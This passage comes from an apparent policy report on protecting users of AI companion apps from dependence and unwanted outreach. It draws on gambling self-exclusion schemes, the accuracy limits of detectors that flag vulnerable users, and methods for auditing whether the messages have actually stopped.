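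*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports that users felt grief and distress when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. These users had built intimate habits around the products and felt as if their companion had become someone else. The paper also cites earlier research by Banks, which found feelings of loss among users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023.

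Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. It first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit before the cut-off, presumably to make the change less abrupt. How those teenagers fared is not well documented.

Companies imposed these losses on users, whereas people who exclude themselves choose the break, know when it can end, and can return to the same character afterwards. The evidence from closures therefore probably overstates the harm of voluntary exclusion. It still gives reason for caution, particularly with people in crisis. Some Replika users credited the app with helping to prevent their suicide. If they had locked themselves out the week before, some might have had nothing else to turn to.

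To reduce the risk, an operator should keep the character and the chat history intact during the exclusion and let the user download the history. The confirmation should come from the company, because a tearful farewell from the character would encourage the user to reconsider. The confirmation should also give the date the user can return and list sources of human help. Under Carran's code, gambling companies should give similar information without marketing.

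The wording of a self-exclusion option also needs care, because some of the 20 long-term users Eom and colleagues interviewed felt stigmatised by safety features meant to protect them. They rejected both prohibition and letting companies do as they like, which suggests that they would prefer an exclusion they control to one imposed on them.

### Message-only or full exclusion

Message-only exclusion avoids most of this harm. The user keeps the companion, its memories and the option of talking to it on a bad night, and loses only the unsolicited messages. They can ask for those again if they miss them.

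Stopping unsolicited messages does nothing for a person who opens the app unprompted at midnight and stays until four. That person would need a way to lock themselves out. An operator that refused to provide one because the user might feel lonely would be overruling the user's own decision, and would earn money by doing so.

The two forms should therefore appear on the same screen, with message-only exclusion first and full exclusion directly below it. Neither should include a plea to stay.

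Gambling registers offer little precedent for blocking messages alone. Spelpaus has no option to block only advertising. Denmark's register, ROFUS, does keep a list called "No thank you to gambling ads", which licensed companies check before they send marketing. ROFUS automatically adds everyone who excludes themselves from gambling to the list. A companion register could keep a similar list for people who want only the messages to stop.

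There is some sign of demand for message-only exclusion. Carran notes that some gamblers may prefer self-exclusion to closing an account because it also protects them from direct advertising. For these people, refusal of service is a side effect. Message-only exclusion might attract more users than gambling registers do, since they would give up so little, but nobody has tested this.

### One app or all of them

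An operator can offer exclusion from its own products without waiting for a law. Carran's code recommends that the exclusion cover all the operator's brands unless the customer chooses otherwise. A complaints handler said in Carran's consultation that players regularly objected when an exclusion failed to carry over to a sister site, while hardly any objected when it did. A companion company's exclusion should likewise cover every character and app it runs, so that a user who has silenced one virtual girlfriend does not hear from another.

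A message-only exclusion list should by default cover every company's companion apps, because blocking unsolicited messages takes little away from the user. Full exclusion from every app is harder to justify as a default, since someone who can't stop talking to one character may use another app harmlessly to practise Spanish.

BetStop doesn't let people choose which companies to exclude. This makes sense for betting, because one bookmaker can easily replace another. A companion is harder to replace, at least if the user is attached to a particular character. But some users rebuild a character in another app, so they should be able to add other apps to a full exclusion.

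Enforcing a common list would take new legislation. In Germany, a gambling company that skips its checks can lose its permit. A Bremen court confirmed this for slot machines in a May 2026 ruling listed in University of Hohenheim's *Newsletter Juni 2026* (2026). Companion app operators have no such permit, so a law would have to rely on fines or require app stores to remove offenders.

Letting other people request an exclusion is a poor fit for adults. A partner who resents the companion could use it to control the user's private life, and the user would have no authority to hear their objections, as a Dutch gambler does. The supporters in Australia's scheme are a better model because the user chooses them. A user could ask for a friend to be notified if the user applies to come back.

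### Matching people without sensitive data

Gambling companies have to know who their customers are, but many companion apps collect little more than an email address. If they collected passport details to run an exclusion scheme, they would create a list of people who feel unable to stop talking to a simulated partner. A leak of that list could do more damage than the unsolicited messages did.

Message-only exclusion doesn't require a passport, because the system only has to match the address a message would go to. The user enters an email address and a phone number, then proves control of both by clicking a link or typing in a code. This also prevents anyone from registering another person as a prank.

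The register can store each address as a hash, a scrambled version that is always the same for the same address. An operator hashes the addresses on its mailing list and asks whether any match. A plain hash isn't secure enough, because an ordinary graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers within minutes and look for matches. The register should mix in a secret key that operators never see. Established cryptographic methods let an operator have the key applied to an address without revealing the address to the register.

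The register should return only yes or no, as BetStop does when a betting company checks a customer. It should also limit how many addresses an operator may check, or a marketing team could use it to search for vulnerable people.

Users can easily evade full exclusion based on an email address by opening a new account with a different address. But the old character and its memories remain locked, and those may be an attached user's main reason to return. Locking the account could therefore keep more users away than it would at a bookmaker, where a new account works just as well as the old one.

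Under Carran's code, an operator that needs to verify someone should freeze the account first and check afterwards, so that verification does not delay the exclusion.

### How long exclusion lasts and how it ends

Carran's code sets a minimum exclusion of three months, with longer options up to indefinite exclusion. It also includes a "panic button" on every page, which blocks gambling with that company for 24 hours. A working group of academics, clinicians, industry staff and people with experience of gambling harm agreed on these terms, and 54 usable consultation responses informed the final text. The terms are based more on judgement than on trials. Casino Guru, which earns money from gambling referrals, paid for the project.

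Three months is a long minimum for a companion app, given the weaker evidence of harm and the comfort the user may lose. Sweden offers ten days and Denmark 24 hours. Reasonable options for full exclusion would be one day, one week, one month, three months, or until further notice with a three-month minimum. Users could lengthen the term at any time but never shorten it, as with BetStop.

When the exclusion term ends, the account should stay locked until the user asks to return, and for another 24 hours after that. Carran recommends both rules, and also recommends that companies not remind people that an exclusion is about to expire. Without the last rule, companies would have an obvious opportunity to have the companion send a message such as "I've been waiting for you" on the final day.

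Message-only exclusion needs no end date. Outreach stays off until the user asks for it, and a delay before it resumes would protect people who ask in a moment of weakness. According to Gamstop, most British banks with gambling blocks wait 48 or 72 hours after a customer switches the block off before allowing gambling payments again. Two days would be a sensible starting point for outreach.

Carran also wants gamblers to be able to block recurring times, such as weekends or paydays, without a full exclusion. This could work especially well for companion apps. Someone who is losing sleep could block the app from midnight to seven every night and still talk to the character after dinner.

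### General assistants and models on the user's own device

Some people also use their AI companion for work. For someone in a relationship with ChatGPT, full exclusion could mean losing help with coursework or a job application. Eom and colleagues distinguish apps that sell a relationship from general assistants, where companionship is a side use.

For assistants, message-only exclusion should cover any message the assistant sends unprompted, except reminders the user has set. Full exclusion could apply to features that the company labels as companions, such as romantic characters or a flirtatious voice. Carran's code similarly lets gamblers exclude themselves from selected activities.

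Requiring the company to also block any conversation that resembles a relationship would be a mistake. Software would have to read every chat to judge whether it had become too intimate, and it would sometimes cut off a person who was merely upset. Without this rule, a user who has fallen in love with a plain assistant would have less protection, but they could still ask the company to lock the whole account.

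A language model that runs on the user's own computer may have no operator to check a list, and anyone able to install such a model can also remove whatever blocks it. These models therefore leave a permanent gap in full exclusion, much as unlicensed casinos do in gambling.

The gap matters less for outreach, because a model on someone's laptop sends nothing unless software triggers it, and a person who set up that software can switch it off. A commercial app that runs its model on the phone and schedules notifications there is a harder case. The developer still decides when the character writes, so the developer should follow the same rules as any other operator, even if no message passes through its servers.

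### Using the phone to hold the signal

An operating system or app store could record a user's self-exclusion instead of a central register. California has chosen this approach for age. AB 1043, as signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to collect the user's age during device account setup, starting on 1 January 2027. When the user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the user's age bracket from the system, which returns one of four. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, but the developer doesn't receive a name or date of birth.

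A no-outreach signal could use the same channel. The user would turn it on once in the phone's settings, and every companion app would receive a yes or no. Nobody would have to compile a national list of names or addresses.

Phones already let people silence an app, but users can undo this in seconds, and the app can prompt them to do so. The signal would cover all companion apps at once and include the two-day delay.

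The age signal has a weakness here because an app requests it when the user opens the app, while outreach goes to people who haven't opened it. If someone turns on the no-outreach signal after a week away, the operator's server won't receive the change. The phone can block push notifications itself, but for email, the system would have to notify operators of the change without waiting for the next launch.

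A signal meant for installed apps might also never affect websites such as Seewa AI, which reaches people by email. Someone with an iPhone and an Android tablet would have to set the signal twice, and app stores would have to decide which apps count as companions. A hashed list of addresses covers email much better. Legislators could reasonably start with the phone signal for push notifications, since much of the infrastructure will exist in 2027, and add the list for email and texts.

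Operators learn from either system that a particular user wants to be left alone, and that information could be misused. A law should forbid them to use it for anything except stopping messages. Operators will also learn less from the signal if many people turn it on for ordinary reasons, such as disliking notifications.

### One user, three apps, 2 a.m.

Suppose a woman has accounts on three companion services. Two are phone apps that she joined with her main email address. The third is a website that emails her at an old address. At 2 a.m., after four hours with the character on the first app, she asks to be excluded. At 8 p.m. the same day, she wants to come back.

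| Design | At 2 a.m. | The other two services | At 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-only, first app | Outreach stops, but she can go on chatting | Both keep writing to her | She can open the app; outreach would take two days to resume |
| Message-only list for all services | The same | The second app stops; the website continues until she lists her old address | The same |
| Message-only phone signal | The same | The second app's notifications stop; the website's emails continue | The same |
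| One-day lock, first app | The app closes at once | Both stay open and keep writing | Refused until 2 a.m. |
| Three-month exclusion, first app | The app closes at once | Both stay open and keep writing | Refused for three months |
| Register modelled on Gamstop | The app may stay open for up to 24 hours | The second app closes too; the website may fail to match her details | Refused for at least six months |

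The copy of Gamstop performs worst. It might let her keep chatting that night, then shut her out of her companions for six months because of a decision she made while exhausted. Locking only the first app takes effect immediately, but the second app may well message her over breakfast, and she could spend the evening there instead.

With the message-only list, she is back in the first app by 8 p.m. If the constant messages were the problem, the list has worked, because she returned without a prompt. But it has failed if she asked at 2 a.m. because she knew she would weaken by evening. The operator can't tell which reason she had, so the sign-up screen has to let her block her own access as well as the messages.

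If she does, outreach stops on every service that can match her address, and the first app also locks for a day. The lock should last longer than 24 hours, until morning, say 8 a.m., so that it doesn't open at 2 a.m., the hour she got into difficulty. When she tries to return at 8 p.m., the company tells her in its own name when the app will open and whom she can call in the meantime.

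## Using vulnerability flags to stop outreach

Self-exclusion helps only people who ask for it, and only about one in seven problem gamblers has ever done so. British gambling companies must also look for signs of harm and stop marketing to customers who show strong signs. A companion operator could do the same with a vulnerability flag, a mark on an account that changes how the operator may treat the user. The user can set the flag, or the operator can infer vulnerability from the user's behaviour or age. Inferring vulnerability may mean searching private conversations, and the operator would often be wrong.

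### What British gambling companies must look for

The duty is a condition of most online gambling licences. The code in the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* requires companies to monitor customers from when they open an account, using at least seven kinds of indicator. The examples below come from the Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022).

| Indicator | Example |
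|---|---|
| Customer spend | Large sums compared with other customers |
| Patterns of spend | Rising deposits, or high amounts around payday |
| Time spent gambling | Longer sessions, or gambling overnight |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, or requests for bonuses after losing |
| Use of gambling management tools | Repeated time-outs, or an earlier self-exclusion |
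| Account indicators | Failed deposits, or several payment methods |

The company's response must match the number and strength of the signs. Weak signs may call for a pop-up about deposit limits, and stronger ones for a phone call and less marketing. Since February 2023, companies have had to stop marketing and block new bonus offers for any customer with "strong indicators of harm". They may also have to set a spending limit or close the account.

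Each company decides for itself which signs count as "strong." According to the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance for remote gambling operators*, a single sign can be strong by nature, an ordinary sign can be unusually pronounced, or several weaker signs can add up. The regulator decided against a fixed list because setting one would have come close to writing the companies' algorithms for them.

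This freedom lets a company set its risk thresholds too high. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka) cites a study of online sports bettors in which fewer than 1% ever crossed any risk threshold. The British code partly addresses this by requiring a company to check that it intervenes with at least as large a share of its customers as the published rate of problem gambling for its products. But a company could meet that minimum by picking customers at random. If 3% of 10,000 customers had a gambling problem, 300 random interventions would reach about nine of the 300 problem gamblers.

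Gambling companies must automate their response to strong signs of harm, so that a customer in trouble at night doesn't have to wait for staff to arrive. They must also let customers contest automated decisions. The code appears to require staff to review every case, but under the Gambling Commission's guidance a full review is necessary only when the customer objects.

A rule for companion AI could borrow most of this, but not the definition of a bonus. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) excludes non-monetary bonuses from the ban and says that features available to all customers are unlikely to count as bonuses. Linky's daily coins and suggestive pictures might fall outside such a ban. A vulnerability flag on a companion account should therefore stop all outreach, whether or not the message offers anything.

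### How well gambling detectors work

The most useful review of the signs that a gambler is at risk is *AI and player risk identification and response* (Ghaharian, Soligo and Bischoff, 2025), which the Massachusetts Gaming Commission funded. It covers 68 studies that used gamblers' account records. In 43 of them, researchers tried to predict who was at risk. The reviewers rated the predictions strong in 20 of those 43 studies, moderate in nine and weak in 14.

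A typical "strong" result was an AUC above 0.75. AUC measures how well a model ranks people. Given one gambler with a problem and one without, a model with an AUC of 0.75 scores the one with a problem higher three times in four. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

These models often predict a proxy for harm rather than harm itself. Only 11 of the predictive studies checked their results against an established questionnaire on problem gambling. The most common alternative was self-exclusion, which 15 studies used. It is convenient because companies already have the records, but Marionneau and colleagues point out that few people with gambling problems exclude themselves and that some people exclude themselves for other reasons.

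Suppose 300 of 10,000 gambling customers have a problem and one in seven of them, or 43, has self-excluded. Training a model on self-exclusion labels the other 257 as harmless gamblers. The model may become good at finding people who are about to seek help but poor at finding those who never will. A companion operator that trained a detector on deleted accounts would make the same mistake.

Many models also detect harm late. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and found that most matched behaviour to problems in the same period. The 13 that predicted later problems usually did so only a day ahead.

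Companies that sell systems for detecting problem gambling advertise accuracy of 80%, 87% or more than 90%. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) explains why such figures mean little. If 10% of customers have a gambling problem, a system that flags nobody is 90% accurate. The paper adds that models transfer poorly between brands and over time. A detector built for Replika might therefore not work on Talkie, or on Replika a year later.

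Some of the early commercial work came from Playtech, a gambling software company whose researchers trained models to predict self-exclusion among 22,500 players. Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) then reported in *Accountability in AI* that one operator's model worked better for women than for men. The model identified a larger share of at-risk women than at-risk men, and a correction narrowed that gap by 44% but made the model somewhat less accurate overall.

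The Massachusetts review also scored 65 individual signs from 0 to 10, based on the number and quality of the studies that had used them. Deposits and withdrawals scored highest. British regulation is moving further toward using financial data. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reports that these assessments will be introduced in stages for high-spending online gamblers. But payments reveal much less about a companion AI subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee.

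The signs that a companion app could copy have weaker evidence behind them. Time of day scored 4.7, slightly below average, and the use of tools such as time-outs scored 4.2. Contact from the customer scored 2.8 and appeared in only one study. These scores measure the evidence for each sign, not its predictive power. Night-time use may still turn out to be a good marker, but gambling research gives a companion operator little reason to assume so.

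### Signs of dependence on a companion

Operators have no established test they could run on their logs to detect dependence on a companion. Researchers have started with a six-sign model of behavioural addiction, which *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts to companions: the chatbot dominates the person's day, they use it to manage their mood, their attachment grows, they feel anxious without it, it disrupts the rest of their life, and they try to quit but can't.

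The researchers collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with a companion. They sorted the companions into ten roles and inferred signs of addiction from what people wrote. Romantic partners were often associated with managing mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). A detector that looked mainly for declarations of love could miss users whose coach or guardian companions disrupt their daily lives.

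An operator can't use these percentages to estimate how many of its users are dependent. People who post on Reddit about a companion are unlikely to be typical users, and for the Character.AI community the researchers kept only fairly popular posts. They also didn't interview or diagnose the people who posted.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. The share is probably much higher on companion apps, since most people use ChatGPT for other things. The estimate also depends on what OpenAI counted as heightened attachment, and experts don't always agree on such matters. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's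 replies in sensitive conversations for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The table suggests five markers for a companion app. They are candidates for testing, and each has innocent explanations.

| Marker | What the operator could record | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time use | More chat between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. than the user's own past average | Shift work or a new baby |
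| Failed attempts to stop | Deleting and reinstalling the app several times | A new phone or a full one |
| Distress at absence | The user writes that they felt panicky while away | A line in a role-play |
| Withdrawal from other people | The user mentions cancelling plans to stay and chat | A friendship that was ending anyway |
| Crisis language | Statements about suicide or self-harm | Song lyrics or fiction |

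The operator can measure the first two from its logs without reading any conversations. The other three require software to interpret what users write, which is harder here than in a bookmaker's customer service chat because users role-play. Someone who writes "I can't live without you" may be describing their own feelings or speaking as a character.

The three British ways of identifying a "strong" sign would also work for companion AI. A user who writes "I've deleted this app twice and I keep coming back" has given a strong sign in one sentence. Being awake at 3 a.m. is a weak sign, but suddenly starting to chat every night and complaining about lost sleep might together count as a strong one.

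Users who go silent leave no new records for a detector to check, a problem gambling companies face less often. Suppose a detector looks at the past seven days, and a woman who had been chatting for six hours a night quit eight days ago. The detector doesn't flag her, and the scheduler sends her "I miss you". The operator therefore has to set the flag based on earlier behaviour and keep it in place throughout the silence.

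Crisis language needs a different response from the other markers. The character should still stop trying to bring the person back, but the company may be wrong to stay completely silent when someone has mentioned suicide and then disappeared. The Gambling Commission expects gambling companies to have a process for such cases, including referral to the emergency services where necessary. Companion operators also need one, separate from their marketing rules.

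### Why most flags will be wrong

Even a fairly good detector will mostly flag people who are not dependent, because so few users are. In a hypothetical app with 10,000 users, 300 (3%) are dependent. The app's detector flags 80% of dependent users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 240 | 60 | 300 |
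| Not dependent | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,210 flagged users are dependent, or about 20%. This share is the detector's precision. It depends heavily on how common dependence is, even if the detector itself stays the same:

| Share of users with the problem | Users flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2,820 | 2,080 | 74% |
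| 3% | 1,210 | 240 | 20% |
| 0.15% | about 1,010 | 12 | 1% |

The first row uses the rate of probable problem gambling among the 945 online casino players studied by Auer and Griffiths (2023) in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*. The last row uses OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A detector that performs well in a research sample with many problem gamblers can be nearly useless on a general assistant, so an operator should report precision among its own users. Only three of the 18 relevant studies reviewed by Marionneau and colleagues used a summary measure that accounts for precision.

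The operator can make the detector more cautious about flagging people. At a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%, it flags 374 people, of whom 180 (48%) are dependent, but it misses 120 dependent users instead of 60.

Whether 20% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let p be the precision, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm on average if:

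p × B > (1 − p) × L

At a precision of 20%, an intervention does more good than harm only if it helps each dependent user more than four times as much as it harms each person wrongly flagged. A lockout would almost certainly fail this test. It would take the companion away from 970 wrongly flagged people, some of whom rely on it for comfort, and the sudden loss could also hurt the 240 it was meant to help. Stopping outreach is more likely to pass, because the 970 could still open the app whenever they like and many would hardly notice the missing messages.

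Some would notice, though. Consider a widower who has opted in to messages from his companion and is usually awake by four in the morning. The detector flags him for night-time use, which can be a sign of a problem he doesn't have, and the messages stop. He may think the character has lost interest in him, or forget to open the app on days when a chat would have cheered him up.

An operator can limit that loss. Reminders and greetings that a user has scheduled should continue, as they would under the draft clause on outreach. The company should also explain the change in its own name and let the user reverse it. A notice such as "We've paused messages from your companion. You can turn them back on in settings" avoids telling users that software has flagged them as dependent. Dependent users could also reverse the pause, so the two-day delay suggested for message-only exclusion would be useful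 here.

### Age prediction, the flag already in use

Operators already infer one kind of vulnerability, being under 18. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. When it is unsure, it applies the teenage settings, which an adult can remove by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

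The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. If a companion app with 10,000 users, 500 of them minors, had the same error rate for minors and also mistook 5% of adults for minors (an invented figure), it would miss 60 minors and flag 440. It would also flag 475 adults, who would make up more than half of the people flagged.

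Those adults could at least prove their age with a document, whereas no document can prove that someone is not dependent on a chatbot. Wrongly flagged adults could still resent giving a selfie or a passport to an app where they have shared sexual fantasies, and some will leave the teenage settings on instead. That does little harm if the only effect is fewer unsolicited messages, but much more if the same flag also removes romance from a relationship of several years.

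Age is also a crude guide to who needs protection, because plenty of teenagers have no problem with a companion and some adults do.

### The dangers of looking for vulnerable users

Scanning a companion's chats for signs of dependence creates a new list of the people who are loneliest or least able to stop, even though the software already processes every message in order to reply. A thief could use the list for blackmail. Users who know about the scan may also stop mentioning bad nights or thoughts of quitting. They would then lose some of the relief of feeling heard, and the detector would become less accurate.

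European data protection law generally requires a company to have explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use health data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection for sensitive data, including health data, extends to information that reveals it indirectly, so a score for dependence or depression would probably qualify. In the United States, Washington's My Health My Data Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data. British bookmakers can cite a licence condition that requires them to monitor customers, but companion operators mostly have no comparable duty to cite, although China's rules on dependence come closer to one.

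Asking for consent would solve the legal problem but make the detector less effective, because users who fear losing contact with a companion have a reason to refuse. If half of the 300 dependent users in the example declined, the detector could find at most 150.

A detector can also treat groups unequally, as Playtech's researchers found with men and women. On a companion app, someone who is housebound may chat for eight hours a day because there is little else to do, and an autistic user may keep to a strict nightly routine. Both could be flagged for habits that cause them no harm. A language model may also detect distress less reliably in some languages or dialects. To check for this, the operator would have to compare error rates between groups, which means collecting still more sensitive information or recruiting volunteers to provide it.

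The most serious risk is that the operator uses the score to choose whom to pursue. Gambling companies can already buy software that makes this easy, such as BetBuddy. Marionneau and colleagues report that its promotional material offered the same customer segmentation for protective interventions, personalised promotions and keeping customers from leaving. A companion app's scheduler could use a dependence score in the same way, and an operator might not notice that an engineer had added the score to the scheduler's inputs.

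### Four ways to make flags safer

| Safeguard | What the operator learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on the user's device | Only that outreach must stop | Does not cover websites that send email |
| Flags that can only reduce contact | The score itself | Depends on keeping marketing staff and software away from it |
| Flags that users set themselves | Whatever the user chooses to declare | Few dependent users may set one |
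| Protective defaults for everyone | Nothing about who is vulnerable | People who want messages have to ask for them |

With on-device scoring, the phone would measure late-night use or repeated reinstallation and send the operator only a signal to stop outreach. This could be the same signal sent when users turn off outreach themselves, which would hide who had been flagged. This would avoid creating a new central list of flagged users, but the operator would still have the chats on its servers and could score them there. Outsiders would also find it harder to check how well the scoring worked across thousands of separate phones.

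A vulnerability flag that can only reduce contact may lower the number of messages or stop them, but may never raise the number or change the wording. In the safest design, the scheduler draws up its list without access to any scores, and a separate program removes the flagged accounts as the last step. Marketing staff could still work out who was flagged by comparing the lists from before and after the removal. If the same step also removed users who had excluded themselves, a missing name would be weaker evidence that the user was flagged.

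A one-way flag also gives the operator a reason to set the threshold so high that almost nobody qualifies, because every flag loses it some return visits. The British minimum rate is one way to prevent this, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how common companion dependence is, which is needed to set the minimum. Until someone does, a regulator could require operators to survey a random sample of users and publish how many of the dependent users their detector had flagged.

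Self-declared flags avoid most of the errors because the person who sets one presumably has a reason. They can also be milder than self-exclusion. A user might tick "I'm trying to cut down" and get fewer messages. But few gamblers use voluntary tools, as Ghaharian and colleagues note in their paper on benchmarks, and those who do may not be the ones who need them most.

Operators could widen this route by acting on what users say in chat. The Gambling Commission does not expect companies to screen every customer for every vulnerability, but it does expect them to act on information they have. In one of its examples, a company kept offering bonuses to a customer who had mentioned a bereavement and a struggle with gambling. A companion user who writes "I need to stop using this app" has given the operator equally clear information. Software could stop the outreach at once without calculating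 a score or storing the conversation anywhere new. It would sometimes mistake role-play for a request, but the user could correct that with a tap.

If outreach is off by default for everyone, the operator can protect dependent users without needing a flag to identify them. Ghaharian and colleagues describe a standard objection to universal gambling limits, that strict limits disrupt people who don't need them and lenient ones fail to protect many who do. The objection is weaker for outreach, because users who want messages can turn them on by changing one setting.

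Turning outreach off by default also makes flags more accurate. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 users in the example opt in, including 150 of the 300 who are dependent. The other 150 get no messages, and the operator doesn't have to identify them. If the same detector then scores only the 2,000 who opted in, it flags 120 of the dependent users and 185 of the rest. Its precision rises from 20% to 39% because dependence is more common in this group. The number of users wrongly excluded from outreach falls from 970 to 185, and only 30 dependent users still receive messages, compared with 60 when the operator relied on the detector alone.

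## Checking that the messages have stopped

On 2 November 2021, the British bookmaker Sky Betting and Gaming emailed a casino offer, "Bet £5 get 100 free spins", to 41,395 people who had excluded themselves from its services. It also sent the email to 249,159 customers who had unsubscribed from its marketing, according to the Gambling Commission's *£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers* (2022). Sky, the company in the RTM case, sent the email during the industry's Safer Gambling Week, as the trade news service Vixio noted.

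The Commission fined Sky £1.17 million, or about £4 per recipient. The Commission's chief executive, Andrew Rhodes, said the fine would have been "a lot higher" if Sky had let any of the self-excluded customers gamble, failed to cooperate, or done too little to prevent a repeat. He blamed "costly errors", but the Commission did not publish a technical cause.

Sky evidently had a suppression list (a list of people a company must not contact), because someone could count exactly how many excluded people had received its emails. It also successfully blocked those people from gambling, but still emailed them. A companion app could likewise lock a user out and keep messaging them. An auditor therefore has to test whether the app still sends messages, because neither a suppression list nor a working lock shows that they have stopped.

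A suppression list can fail if a marketing team uses last week's copy or a new email tool never checks the list. It can also fail if a scheduler prepares the morning's messages at midnight and removes excluded users only then, because someone who opts out at 2 a.m. will still get a message from the character at 8 a.m. To prevent these failures, the operator should check the list at the moment of sending and make every channel go through the same check.

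### Four checks

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent test accounts | Messages that reach a phone or inbox | Faults that affect only old or unusual accounts |
| The operator's message log | Messages to real excluded users | Messages from a tool that does not write to the log |
| Scheduler settings before and after the rule | New triggers and relabelled messages | Pressure in text that a language model writes |
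| Review of message text | Pressure in farewells, emails and greetings | Why a particular user received the message |

**Test accounts.** The auditor sets up accounts as in the month-long audit described earlier and waits until they start receiving outreach. The auditor then excludes most of them from outreach and leaves the rest as controls. If the controls also stop receiving messages, the operator may have paused outreach for everyone, so the silence is weak evidence that the exclusion worked. The operator must not know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it could block messages to them by hand.

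The operator should log every message with its account, time, channel and text, when the user last wrote, and whether the user had opted out when it was sent. The log should also include a reason for sending that is specific enough for an auditor to find the rule behind it, such as "silent for 72 hours, rule 14" rather than "engagement". For a learned scheduler, the entry should include the model version and the score that led to the message.

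The auditor can then find every message sent to an excluded user. To test whether the log is complete, the auditor checks that it includes the messages the control accounts received and compares its totals with those of the delivery services. If the log lists 1,000,000 emails in June but the email provider delivered 1,040,000, another tool sent the missing 40,000.

British gambling companies must also be able to produce evidence that a customer consented to electronic marketing, under a code quoted in the Gambling Commission's *Sanction for Bonne Terre Limited* (2022), which uses Sky's legal name. A rule for companion AI could likewise treat any message without a record of consent as a breach. Companion messages can be intimate, so the auditor should work with coded account numbers and read only a sample of the text.

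**Scheduler settings.** The auditor saves a copy of the triggers, thresholds and training objective before the rule takes effect and compares it with a later copy. If the "day-three reminder" disappears but a new "memory update" goes to everyone who has been silent for three days, the operator has kept the same trigger under a new name. Weekly totals can also reveal this kind of renaming. If re-engagement messages fall from 500,000 to zero while account notices rise from 20,000 to 400,000, the auditor should read the notices.

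### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor excludes 300 test accounts from messaging and none of them receives a message. If messages still reach a share p of excluded accounts at random, the chance that none of the 300 receives one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Among 100,000 real users who have opted out, up to about 1,000 could still be receiving messages.

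Dividing three by the number of accounts gives nearly the same limit:

| Excluded test accounts, all silent | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | People affected among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Few auditors could run 30,000 accounts, but the log covers all 100,000 people, so it is better for finding rare failures. The test accounts are mainly useful for checking whether the log is accurate.

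The calculation assumes that failures affect accounts at random, and Sky's probably did not. If a mailing goes to everyone on a suppression list, a single test account on that list is enough to detect it, provided someone is monitoring the account that day. But if the operator forgot to apply the list to accounts opened before 2024, 300 new test accounts would receive nothing, however many older users were still getting messages. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping some test accounts for years and asking long-standing users who have opted out to forward any messages they receive.

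The auditor also needs to know how many of the test accounts would have received a message without the exclusion. If the scheduler sends messages to only one in five silent users, chosen at random, about 60 of the 300 would have received one. The auditor can then conclude only that the suppression list fails less than about 5% of the time. If the operator later messages every silent user, up to 5,000 of the 100,000 could receive one despite the exclusion.

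If one of the 300 accounts receives a message, the best estimate of the failure rate is 0.33%, and the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The auditor should look for the cause before relying on either figure, because the fault may affect every account with the same settings. Whether one message breaks the law depends on the rule. The British duty on self-exclusion requires operators to take "all reasonable steps", so a regulator would also look at what the operator had done to prevent the message.

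### When the pressure moves elsewhere

An operator that is no longer allowed to message absent users has more reason to stop them from leaving. To check for this, an auditor can run the same farewell script before and after the rule takes effect and count the manipulative replies. If 37% of replies are manipulative beforehand, the average for the companion apps in the goodbye study, the auditor needs about 380 farewells in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 47%. Software can play the user, as it did in that study, so the test costs little.

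The operator may also move messages to a channel the rule does not mention. California's default for children covers push notifications but not email, so an auditor there should check both.

The same pressure is also likely to appear in the first line a user sees on reopening the app. A greeting such as "I've missed you" may make the next absence harder. Auditors can apply the coding sheet for outreach to these greetings and check whether the share that claims longing, worry or distress has risen. A rise would show a regulator that the operator had found another way to apply the pressure. It would not mean that message-only exclusion had failed, since the user chose to keep the companion.

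All these comparisons need a record from before the rule took effect, which an outsider usually cannot reconstruct later. Auditors have until the end of December 2026 to collect one for Washington and Oregon, and until the end of June for most of California's new rules.

### Colorado's test of reasonable measures

Colorado has gone furthest in describing how an operator might show that its safeguards work. From January 2027, its Chatbot Safety Act will require reasonable measures against simulated emotional dependence in conversations with minors. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August, list four main factors for judging those measures:

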